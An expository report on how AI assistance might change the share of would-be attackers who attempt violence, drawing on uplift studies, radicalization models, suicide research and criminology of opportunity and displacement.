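# AI assistance and the share of would-be attackers who act

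## What uplift means and where the number of attempts enters

In AI safety research, *uplift* is how much access to an AI system changes what a person can do or does, compared with the counterfactual in which they have only their other resources. Researchers and AI companies use the word mostly for harmful tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a biological weapon. A chatbot's dangerous-looking answer gives little or no uplift if the same answer is on the first page of a web search.

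Most of the research concerns people who are already trying. In an uplift study, experimenters split volunteers into two groups, give one group an AI model, set both groups the same task and compare the results. These studies usually measure how much more likely an attempt is to succeed with AI help. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose expressing this as a ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and 5 means that people did five times as well. If unaided people cannot do the task at all, the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has made an incapable person capable.

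People use "uplift" more loosely than this suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK government's AI safety institute focuses on bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends deriving it from an explicit risk model that specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. It also points out that an AI capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through someone's intentions and actions.

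In an experiment, the experimenter assigns the task to volunteers, but outside the laboratory nobody assigns it. A would-be attacker, meaning a person who wants a violent attack to happen and has considered carrying it out, may never try, and comparing task scores doesn't show whether they will.

### The product and its parts

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is a product of five numbers:

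**expected successes = N × i × p × a × s**

Here *N* is the number of people in some starting population, *i* the share of them who form an intention to attack, *p* the share of those with an intention who prepare, *a* the share of those who prepare who go on to attempt an attack, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The usual question about uplift concerns only *s*. The formula is a way of counting people and makes no claim about psychology. People can skip a stage, go back to an earlier one, or move through two quickly. The formula also allows each person only one attempt a year, which fits attacks that tend to end in arrest or death but fits cybercrime poorly.

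The first stage in this scheme is belief, which means holding an extreme idea that could justify violence, for instance that members of some group deserve to die. People can hold such an idea without acting on it, and the two-pyramids model in psychology treats radicalization of opinion and radicalization of action as separate processes. The same arithmetic applies to attackers with a private grievance and no ideology, but it starts from a different population.

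A person has an intention once they mean to commit violence rather than merely approve of it, even if their plan is still vague about target, date and method.

Preparation is the work before the attack, which includes choosing a target, raising money, learning what the attack requires, and getting materials. It takes time, leaves traces, and gives the would-be attacker many chances to lose interest or lose their nerve.

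An attempt starts when the person starts trying to carry out the attack, but where preparation ends and the attempt begins is partly a matter of choice. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count a novice as having made an attempt after more than two weeks of trying to cause large-scale harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets the threshold at roughly a month of effort. A researcher studying shootings would probably count most of that effort as preparation. An attempt rate, the share of a stated population that starts a real attempt in a stated period, therefore means little unless whoever uses it defines an attempt.

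Three kinds of constraint hold people back. One is motivation, which is how strongly a person wants to carry out the attack, weighed against their fears and moral restraints. It most obviously affects *i*, but a person also needs enough of it to keep going through months of dull or frightening work.

Opportunity covers the outside conditions that permit an attack, namely access to targets and materials and the absence of people who would intervene. A locked door can stop an attempt under way or deter someone from starting one, so opportunity affects both *a* and *s*.

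Capability is the knowledge, skill and resources needed to complete the attack. It belongs most naturally with *s*, where uplift studies put it. But people have some idea of their own chances. As Righetti observes, someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success seems less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. If that is right, an AI model that makes people more capable may also raise *p* and *a*, even if its output never mentions motives.

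### Two ways to double the number of attacks

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000,000 people hold an extreme belief. In a given year, 1,000 of them intend to attack, 100 of those prepare, 10 attempt, and 1 succeeds. The share who go on to the next stage is one in a thousand at the first step and one in ten at each later step.

If AI help doubles the chance of success from 10% to 20%, ten people attempt and two succeed on average. If it instead doubles the share of preparers who attempt, twenty people attempt, each with a 10% chance, and again two succeed on average. The chance of a year with no successful attack is also nearly equal, at about 11% in the first case and 12% in the second if the attempts are independent. Anyone who counted only successful attacks would therefore have little chance of telling the two cases apart.

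The number of failed attempts differs, though. Nine failed in the original year. Doubling the success chance reduces that to eight, while doubling the share who attempt raises it to eighteen. Failed attacks can still injure people, and each one takes up police time.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call a higher probability of success "efficacy uplift" and a larger quantity of attacks "volume uplift". Their nine models of cyberattack scenarios combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. AI increased the estimated harm through all four factors, and none dominated. The experts they consulted on one of the scenarios disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. This difference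 fits the state of the evidence, but it also arises partly because only the probabilities are capped at 1.

A fairly small experiment can measure a change in the chance of success. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 volunteers in each group, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). Such an experiment cannot measure a change in the share of people who attempt an attack, because the experimenter decides that the volunteers will make an attempt. Evidence on that share has to come from case histories, police records, the logs of AI companies, or the behavior of people who had a real choice.

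The countermeasures also differ. If attempts become more likely to succeed, defenders can make the work harder by having models withhold technical help, screening orders for dangerous materials, or protecting targets. Some of these steps also discourage people from starting. If twice as many people start, defenders need more investigators to find the additional cases. They also need to pay more attention to the time before an attack, when a relative or a moderator might notice something.

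The two doublings give the same expected number of successful attacks only if the ten extra people are as competent as the first ten, and they may well not be. A marginal attacker, someone who attempts only because some condition such as AI help changed, might be less skilled or less determined. If the ten newcomers had a 5% chance each, the expected total would be 1.5. The average success rate would fall to 7.5% even though the AI had made nobody less capable, and an analyst who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the danger had gone down.

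A risk model that assumes AI assistance doesn't change the number of attempts can miss the whole increase in harm. Clymer and colleagues estimate annual harm by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the damage from a success, and the chance of success averaged over how long people are willing to work. Uplift is the harm with the AI model minus the harm without it, and both terms use the same number of attempts. So if AI help doubled the number of attempts without changing the chance of success, the calculated uplift would be zero, whatever number of attempts the analyst used, and the extra successful attack in the example would not be counted. Clymer and colleagues list the fixed number of attempts among their assumptions and acknowledge that some of these are false, though they think an analyst can make all of them conservative. To make this one conservative, the analyst would have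 to overstate something else, such as the chance of success.

### The share of whom?

"The fraction who act" has no meaning unless we specify the group it is a fraction of. The table takes the ten attempts from the invented example and adds an invented country of 100 million adults.

| Group | Size | Ten attempts a year as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |
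| People with the extreme belief | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People with an intention | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People who prepare | 100 | 1 in 10 |

All four rows describe the same ten people, but the top and bottom shares differ by a factor of a million. If 1 in 100 people with an intention make an attempt, an analyst who mistakenly applied that share to everyone with the belief would predict 10,000 attempts a year instead of ten.

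The choice of group matters even within a single model. Righetti states rates per million people per year and guesses a rate ten times higher for people with doctorates in laboratory biology than for people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering. The time period also needs to be stated, because a share that looks negligible over one year can be considerably larger over a lifetime.

The choice of denominator also affects how many people a study would need. If AI help doubled the attempt rate among believers, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 2.4 million believers in each group to detect the change by the same statistical standards. The invented country doesn't have that many. Among people with an intention, where the rate would rise from 1% to 2%, researchers would need only about 2,300 per group, but the country has just 1,000 such people, and they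 have good reasons not to volunteer for a study.

AI can also change the denominator, the number of people who intend to attack, so the share who attempt is safe to interpret only alongside the number of attempts. If conversations with chatbots raised the number of people with an intention from 1,000 to 2,000, and attempts rose from 10 to 15, the share would fall from 1% to 0.75% even though the number of attempts had risen by half.

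### What developers' thresholds cover

The leading AI companies publish frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model calls for stronger safeguards. Most of the wording concerns help to a person who is already attempting an attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar threshold, "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, from a framework that relies on uplift studies to quantify it.

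In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments, which are evidence about what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also bases its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons on capability, namely whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. But at that threshold, it recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. On a plain reading, that likelihood includes the chance that they try. A flawless uplift study could establish that a model doubles the success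 chance, from 10% to 20% in the invented example. If the model also doubled the share of preparers who attempt an attack, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from one to four, but the study would measure only the change in the success chance.

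## Why most people with extreme beliefs never act

After September 11, 2001, researchers and security officials tried to explain how a person becomes a terrorist, and most of their early explanations were sequences of steps. In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam described a narrowing staircase that leads from a sense of injustice, through anger and a morality that justifies terrorism, to joining a terrorist group and finally to killing. New York police analysts Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt proposed four stages in 2007. Both accounts treat the move from approving of violence to taking part in it as one more step, and neither explains much about why so few people take it. This way of thinking is often pictured as a conveyor belt that carries anyone who adopts the ideas on to violence.

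### The two pyramids

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaces the conveyor belt model with two pyramids. The opinion pyramid sorts people by what they think about a cause. Neutral people, at the base, don't care about the cause. Sympathizers believe in it but don't justify violence for it, while justifiers do. The few people at the top feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence. The action pyramid sorts people by what they do. The inert, at the base, do nothing for the cause. Activists stick to legal politics, radicals break the law, and terrorists, at the top, commit illegal acts that target civilians.

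Everyone has a place in both pyramids, and people can skip levels going up or down. Someone can justify suicide bombing and never act on that belief, or carry a bomb for a group whose cause never interested them much. Of the stages introduced earlier, belief begins with the justifiers. The sense of obligation at the top comes close to intention, although a person can feel obliged for years without making a plan. Preparation and attempts belong to the action pyramid.

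The case for separating opinion from action rests partly on ordinary social psychology. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies of attitudes and behavior and concluded that the two were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related than closely related. McCauley and Moskalenko also cite their own survey scales, on which willingness to take legal political action and willingness to take illegal or violent action were distinct dimensions. That supports the division between activists and radicals, but both scales measure what people expect to do, so they don't test whether opinion and action are separate. In another study, researchers rated the websites of fifteen extremist groups. Activist and radical groups wrote in much the same way, while terrorist groups showed more interest in power and less complex thinking. So opinion and action are at least partly related, at any rate for groups.

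Lone attackers seem the most likely people to go straight from belief to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that many of them have motives besides ideology, because they resemble school attackers, with a grievance, few social ties and often depression. Others are socially connected but have unusually strong sympathy for victims. One of them, Clayton Waagner, twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with hoax threats, after a moment of intense grief over a stillborn granddaughter. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that people like Waagner are a challenge to their model, because strong emotion seems to have led them directly from opinion to action.

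### Where the 99 percent comes from

McCauley and Moskalenko's main justification for the model is that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. The figure is based on rough estimates. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko projected this to about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with "perhaps hundreds" of people involved in jihadist action. In a later article for ProSocial World, McCauley estimated that about 100,000 US Muslims approved of such attacks and that fewer than a thousand, or under 1%, were seen as security threats.

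The larger estimate fits the 2016 internet polls reported in *The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020), in which 8% to 10% of US Muslims gave one of the two approving answers. If 5% of US Muslim adults is 50,000 people, 10% is 100,000.

However, a count of "security threats" can include people who will never attempt an attack and miss attackers who worried nobody beforehand. If only people who had attempted an attack were counted, and there were, say, 50 of them, the share would be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100. "Never" is also too strong for a count taken at one moment, because the figure covers no stated period and some of the other 99,000 may act later.

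Other researchers repeat the number, but that adds little support. The largest review of the field, for example, gives "less than 1%" and cites McCauley and Moskalenko for it.

Belief could be a powerful cause of violence even if exactly 99% of believers never act. Suppose that of the thousand people seen as threats, 900 come from the 100,000 who approve of suicide bombing and 100 come from the other 900,000 adults. The approvers would then be 81 times as likely to become threats as everyone else, yet 99.1% of them would still do nothing. Many causes of rare behavior follow this pattern. The other half of McCauley and Moskalenko's argument, that many people take up violence without the ideas, does count against the conveyor belt theory, but they support it with case histories and give no percentage.

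### What the surveys measured

The denominator of the fraction depends on what people meant by their answers. McCauley quotes a survey question on whether suicide bombing and other violence against civilians is justified "to defend Islam from its enemies", which respondents answer with often, sometimes, rarely or never. The question doesn't specify a place or target, or cover whether the respondent wants an attack to happen. Those who approve are justifiers in the opinion pyramid, and there may be few would-be attackers among them. McCauley measures sympathy with a separate question, on whether the war on terrorism was a war against Islam. The share who agreed that it was fell from 47% to 30% between January and June 2016, while approval of violence barely changed, so even levels within the opinion pyramid can change separately.

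Surveys of this kind also tend to overestimate support for violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) examines why between 8% and 40% of Americans appeared to support political violence when so little of it occurs. Its four survey experiments, with 4,904 respondents, used clearer questions and checked who was paying attention. The median estimate was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% for the earlier estimates.

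Part of the gap came from vague wording, which left respondents to decide what "violence" covered. The rest came from disengaged respondents. According to UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered*, earlier surveys offered no "I don't know" option, so these people picked arbitrary answers. On the usual scale, four of the five answers count as accepting violence, so someone who answers at random has an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter. If a tenth of the sample did this and everyone else rejected violence, the survey would still report 8% support. The Polarization Research Lab notes in its summary of the study that most measurement errors inflate estimates of a rare view, because far more people can be wrongly counted as holding it than as not holding it.

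In September 2025, Kennedy asked 520 Americans two questions from a widely reported poll and had an AI interviewer ask about their answers, as described in *Support for Violence in the U.S.* *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, reports preliminary results in which far fewer of them endorsed political violence than recent polls had suggested. Westwood and colleagues had criticized surveys by the political scientists Kalmoe and Mason, who objected in a published letter that violent views vary with partisan context in both teams' data, so politics matters beyond a person's general aggressiveness. They were defending what the answers mean more than how high the percentages are.

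Westwood and colleagues' correction can't simply be applied to the polls of US Muslims, because it comes from a study of partisan violence in the wider population. But those polls have the same weakness. Two of the four answers to the suicide bombing question count as approval, so if one in ten respondents answered at random, that alone would produce 5% approval. If the overstatement were as large as the one Westwood and colleagues found, the 100,000 approvers would shrink to about 16,000, and a thousand threats would be 6% of that number. It would still be clear that most believers don't act, but the 99% figure would no longer hold. Depending on the choice of numerator and denominator, the share who act could be anywhere from well under 0.1% to several percent.

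### Joining without believing

People can also turn to violence without first holding radical ideas, and McCauley and Moskalenko list several ways this happens. Some follow a friend or lover who already belongs to a group, or want status and excitement. Some begin with small illegal favors and go on to do more. Others have lost a job, a home or a relative, and join the group for company. Moskalenko and McCauley (2026), in *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism*, add pressures inside groups, where like-minded people push each other toward extremes and isolated members have nobody else to check their views against.

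The psychiatrist Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that family and friendship ties were central to how they got involved. Some of the people he describes took up the ideology only after joining. An interviewer who met them in prison would hear sincere extreme beliefs and could easily assume the beliefs had come first.

This complicates the formula for expected attacks, which starts with a population *N* and multiplies by the share who move on at each stage. If *N* counts only people with an extreme belief, the formula leaves out attackers who did not start with one. An analyst could use a broader population, but would then have to estimate a rate for people with no visible sign of extremism, which is much harder.

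### The ABC model and the argument over it

Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen (2022), in *The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) Model of Violent Extremism*, argue that existing models don't properly separate sympathy for violence from involvement in it. Instead of a pyramid, they use a graph. One axis is how much a person sympathizes with ideologically justified violence, and the other is how far the person takes part in it. Each person is a point on the graph, which moves as their sympathy or involvement changes. A quiet supporter who joins a group and later leaves it, still sympathetic to violence, would move a long way on the involvement axis but hardly at all on the sympathy axis.

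They also sort the causes into three kinds. Structural motivators are conditions such as repression, corruption, poverty and discrimination. Individual incentives are what a person stands to gain, including pay, protection, status, adventure, belonging and revenge. Enabling factors make sympathy or involvement easier, for instance through contact with people already involved. In the model's diagram, structural motivators drive attitudes, individual incentives drive behavior, and enabling factors drive both.

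McCauley welcomed the support of Khalil and colleagues but had objections. He was somewhat surprised that they had criticized a single pyramid he had drawn in 2008 and since abandoned, rather than his two-pyramids model. He was also startled by their claim that political grievances drive opinion but not action. Khalil and colleagues soften this claim by allowing that grievances make people more open to incentives, but lone attackers often leave manifestos that directly cite a grievance, and someone like Waagner gave up a family for no obvious personal gain. McCauley also pointed out that their model included no way to measure a person's position on either axis, and that he knew of no repeated measurements of real individuals that could be used to draw the paths it shows.

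He was also unsure whether the theory of causes was part of the model or only a suggestion. In their reply, the three authors separated the core of the model from its "optional extra" elements, explained how they deal with people who seem to act for a group's benefit, and recommended measuring attitudes and behaviors in ways specific to each context. Context-specific measures are sensible for fieldwork, but they make rates from different places hard to compare.

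One case in McCauley's commentary suggests that motivation and opportunity are not always independent. Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, praised jihad and suicide bombing online for months but did nothing more. Then Jordanian intelligence officers forced him to go to Pakistan to contact al-Qaeda's leadership. There he met militants who could equip him, and he killed several CIA officers in a suicide attack. Al-Balawi wrote that he would have been ashamed to refuse once the militants offered him the bomb. The opportunity gave him a motive he had lacked, or at least strengthened a weak one enough for him to act.

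Separating belief from action has practical uses. McCauley reports that British parole officers who supervise people convicted of terrorism offenses have found it useful to stop arguing about grievances. They concede that Western forces have done terrible things in Muslim countries, then ask whether violence helps anyone. They aim to move the person down the action pyramid without trying to move them down the opinion pyramid. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) applies the ABC model to prevention and recommends looking for behavioral warning signs, on the grounds that prevention is less accurate when it treats extreme beliefs and extreme acts as the same thing.

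### What predicts attitudes, intentions and behavior

If opinion and action are separate, different things should predict them. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 127 studies from 20 countries. It treats three outcomes separately: radical attitudes (support for violence in the name of a cause), radical intentions (willingness to take part in it) and radical behaviors (actual involvement, from minor political violence to terrorism).

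Radical attitudes correlated at .48 with radical intentions and at .30 with radical behaviors, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. A correlation of .30 is moderate by the standards of the field, but it means that differences in attitude statistically account for only about 9% of the variation in behavior. Even that figure may be too high, because some of the underlying studies asked the same respondents about both their attitudes and their own acts.

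The table lists some of the other factors. A dash means there was no pooled estimate, and an asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be zero.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling a duty to obey the law | −.55 | – | −.22 |
| Thrill-seeking | .31 | – | .19 |
| Religious conversion | .15 | .15 | .01* |
| Excuses for wrongdoing ("moral neutralization") | .32 | .36 | – |
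| Sense that one's group is deprived | .16 | .36 | – |
| Anger | .14 | .40 | .20* |
| Low self-control | .25 | – | .28 |
| Criminal history | .29 | – | .35 |
| Delinquent or radical friends | .17 | – | .30 |
| Unemployment | .05 | .06* | .19 |
| Being male | .10 | .10 | .39 |

The difference between attitudes and intentions is clearest for anger and a sense of group deprivation. Both correlate modestly with approving of violence and much more strongly with being willing to commit it, and the margins of error don't overlap. Conversion, thrill-seeking and a feeling of duty to the law are all more weakly related to behavior than to attitudes, and again the margins of error don't overlap.

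Being male, being out of work and having delinquent friends appear to matter more for behavior. Recent job loss and previous imprisonment also correlated with behavior, at .37 and .63 (the largest figure in the review), but neither has a counterpart in the attitude results. These factors look much like the causes of ordinary crime. The estimates are uncertain, however. The margins of error are wide, the imprisonment figure comes from only two estimates, and when Wolfowicz and colleagues removed a single study, the correlation for friends dropped from .30 to .18. Many factors also haven't been measured the same way at every stage, which is why there are dashes. Researchers who study intentions have mostly asked about feelings and identity, while those who study behavior have looked at criminal records and employment.

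Five of the studies of behavior compared terrorists with the general population, and seven compared them with non-violent radicals. Only the second comparison bears directly on why some believers act, because terrorists may differ from the general population in ways that explain their beliefs rather than their violence. In 2010, Jamie Bartlett and colleagues compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups felt excluded, distrusted the government and hated Western foreign policy. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined protests, attended university and had jobs, and the terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam. With only 28 radicals, the study is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that grievance does little to distinguish believers who act from those who don't.

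Nearly all of the evidence that Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled comes from surveys taken at a single moment, so it can't show that a factor came before the violence or caused it. A newer study by Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) has more data but measures intentions rather than actions. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* tested the twelve strongest predictors of such intentions against one another among 10,407 people in 40 countries. Three were consistently predictive: excuses that justify violence, an obsessive attachment to the cause, and a feeling of discrimination. Among 80 jailed jihadists in Spain, discrimination was a weaker and less certain predictor than the other two. But Bélanger and colleagues asked the prisoners about their current willingness to use violence and had no non-violent believers to compare them with, so the study can't show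 what made them act.

### Thinking about suicide and attempting it

Suicide researchers have faced the same problem for longer and with far more data. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a 1989 study in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts at some point, while 5% had made an attempt. If everyone who attempted had also had such thoughts, about one in nine of those with the thoughts went on to an attempt. (Thoughts of killing someone else are commoner still. In one survey, as many as 91% of students reported having had them.)

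The psychologists David Klonsky and Alexis May argued in 2014 that theories of suicide should explain how suicidal thoughts develop and how people move from thoughts to attempts as separate processes. They called this an "ideation-to-action" framework. They proposed it partly because depression and hopelessness strongly distinguish people who think about suicide from people who don't, but do much less to distinguish people who attempt it from people who only think about it. A clinician who relied on such factors could identify many people in distress and still have little idea which of them were in immediate danger.

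Their three-step theory followed in 2015. In the first step, pain combined with hopelessness leads a person to think about suicide. In the second, the thoughts grow stronger if the pain outweighs the person's connection to other people, or to a role or project that makes life worth living. The third step, from a strong wish to an attempt, depends on the capacity to act, which varies with temperament, past experience and practical circumstances. Under the theory, a person attempts suicide only if they have both the wish and the capacity.

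The parallel with suicide has limits. An attack on other people usually takes more preparation, involves moral restraints about harming others, and gives police and bystanders a reason to intervene. Terrorism researchers also have no equivalent of the large surveys that ask about both suicidal thoughts and attempts. But they can still use the method of comparing people who act with people who have the same wish and don't. Most research on radicalization lacks this comparison.

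### Changing one transition

These models predict different effects from a change at a single stage. In the invented country described earlier, 1,000,000 people hold an extreme belief, 1,000 intend an attack, 100 prepare and 10 attempt one in a given year. Suppose propaganda or a persuasive chatbot doubles the number of believers and changes nothing else. In the conveyor belt model, attempts double to 20. If four of the original ten attackers had joined for friendship or status and never held the belief, only the number of believing attackers doubles, from six to 12, and the total rises to 16. The total would be lower still if the new believers were less committed than the old ones, which seems likely.

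Opinion could matter more than this through its effect on norms. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to mass opinion as a source of norms that can encourage or discourage violence. A million new sympathizers who never act might still convince a few others that an attack would win them admiration.

If belief stayed constant but the share of preparers who attempt an attack doubled, as in the earlier example, opinion surveys would show no change. Anyone who used polls to monitor the danger would miss the extra attempts, and might also raise a false alarm if approval of violence surged but hardly anyone acted on it.

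The effect of help with capability is harder to predict because it depends on why people stopped. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 people with an intention never prepare. Making the task easier could produce many new attempts if most of them hold back because they expect to fail, but it would change very little if they are frightened, have moral doubts or don't want it enough. Klonsky and May's theory allows for both outcomes, since it treats capacity as decisive only for people whose wish is already strong. We can't tell from the surveys or case histories how many of the 900 hold back for each reason.

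Al-Balawi's case suggests that a change at one stage may also affect others. He had held the belief for months, and the offer of a weapon gave him some of the motive as well as the means. If that happens often, easier access would increase both the number of people who intend an attack and the share of them who attempt one, and multiplying separate rates would underestimate the effect.

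## Evidence that means and opportunity change how many people act

Research on radicalization mostly concerns beliefs and grievances, so it offers little help in judging how many would-be attackers hold back because an attack looks too difficult. Criminologists have more relevant evidence, since they have spent decades studying why crime rises or falls when the people in a place stay much the same.

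### Three theories of the move to action

Between 1960 and 1975, the reported robbery rate in the United States rose by 263% and the burglary rate by about 200%, although the conditions people usually blame for crime, such as poverty and lack of schooling, had generally improved. In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed an explanation that became known as routine activity theory. A crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no "capable guardian" is there to intervene. After the Second World War, more people spent their days away from home, and their homes contained more valuable goods that were light enough to carry. Burglary could therefore increase even if no more people were inclined to steal.

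The theory takes motivation as given. Cohen and Felson describe the offender as both inclined and able to commit the crime, which combines two constraints that this report needs to separate. The theory implies that the share of people preparing a violent attack who attempt one depends partly on access to targets and on who is nearby, even if nobody's beliefs change.

Per-Olof Wikström, a criminologist at Cambridge, gives morality a larger part in his situational action theory. The University of Cambridge summarizes its central hypothesis as P × E → A. P is a person's propensity for crime, which depends on their moral rules about breaking the law and their ability to exercise self-control. E is their exposure to settings that encourage crime, which covers a place's norms and the opportunities and frictions the person meets there. A is the act, and the arrow stands for a two-step process in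 which the person first sees the crime as an option and then chooses it.

The multiplication sign stands for an interaction. Someone whose morals rule out killing never considers it, so an easy opportunity makes no difference to them. A person with few scruples may respond strongly to the same opportunity. Easier means would then add attacks mainly among people who already regard violence as an option. Bouhana and Wikström's *Theorizing Terrorism* examined whether the theory could serve as a framework for the causes of terrorism, but it was a first step toward a research program and did not test the theory. Tests of the theory often use imagined situations. For instance, *An experimental test of Situational Action Theory of crime causation* (Sattler, van Veen and colleagues, 2022) varied the moral context and the deterrents in scenarios given to 3,088 people in Germany. Experiments like this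 can separate the two steps, but they record what people say they would do.

In *Policing Terrorism*, a 2008 manual for American police chiefs, Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke treat terrorists as criminals with political aims. They pay little attention to motives and concentrate on what an attack requires. They sum up the qualities attackers look for in a weapon with the acronym MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable (small and light enough to carry or steal), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. They think availability may matter most. Guns and explosives fit these criteria well, which would explain why most attackers use them. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are hard to get, complicated, unpredictable and dangerous to the attacker's own side.

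Newman and Clarke drew up their list of nine weapon qualities by trying to think like terrorists, and they expected research to refine it, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis. One of their examples suggests that attackers don't choose a weapon just because it is available. Manufacturers had produced an estimated 700,000 shoulder-fired missiles since the 1970s, and older ones were cheap on the black market, yet nobody seemed to have used one against a US airliner. If attackers weigh all nine qualities, an AI model that explains a complicated weapon improves only one or two of them.

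### The British gas supply

The best-known evidence that easier access to means leads to acts that would not otherwise occur comes from suicide. In the early 1960s, British homes used gas that contained carbon monoxide, and many people killed themselves with it. Over the following years, the industry switched to gas with little or no carbon monoxide. The switch was a natural experiment because the industry made it for reasons unrelated to suicide.

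Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides in England and Wales fell 35% between 1963 and 1975, from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicides in most other European countries kept rising. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963, or about 2,290 deaths, and for almost none by 1975.

These figures give a rough idea of how many people switched to another method. Suicides by all other methods rose from about 3,430 in 1963 to at most 3,693 in 1975, an increase of about 260. Even if all of those additional people would otherwise have used gas, only about 12% of the gas suicides had moved to another method. This assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. If they would have fallen for unrelated reasons, more people switched than the totals indicate.

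Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides declined among men and women of all ages, in step with the fall in the gas's carbon monoxide content. But suicides by other methods increased, markedly in some groups. Unemployment may explain part of that increase. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, note that unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and that rising unemployment had previously accompanied more suicides in Britain. Suicide by means other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of .88. If hard times were pushing suicide up, detoxifying the gas prevented more deaths than the raw totals show. However, any two series that rise over the same decades will correlate strongly, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and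 probably indirect.

The effect was smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands, which also detoxified their gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, looked for evidence that people had switched methods. They took an increase in poisoning by solids and liquids, the nearest substitute for gas, as a sign of switching, and a general increase in every other method as a sign that more people were becoming suicidal. They favored the second explanation but could not rule out the first. The case for England and Wales is strong, but removing a common method may not always save a third of the lives.

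Clarke and Mayhew reasoned about crime in general that if many people abandon a decision as serious as suicide when one easy method disappears, then opportunity can determine whether an act happens at all, as well as when and how. In their account, people choose suicide when their moral restraints have weakened and they have a means that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. But kitchen gas was unusually easy to use. It required no purchase, skill or planning, so it was available throughout a crisis that might last only hours. Most ways of attacking other people take much longer to arrange, so the gas evidence applies best to attacks with simple, familiar weapons and less well to projects that take months.

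### What happens when someone blocks a crime

When prevention blocks a crime, offenders sometimes switch to another time, place, target, method or offense, which criminologists call displacement. Critics of situational prevention have long objected that it will simply displace crime in this way. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of prevention projects, which together contained 574 checks for displacement or its opposite. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found "diffusion of benefits", meaning that crime also fell in places or ways that the project hadn't targeted. The usual explanation for diffusion is that offenders don't know exactly where the new risk ends.

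Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, breaks the results down by type.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26% figure is the share of checks that found displacement of any size, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of displacement with the size of the benefit in only 13 of the studies, and only for movement between places. In those studies, the displacement tended to be smaller than the benefit.

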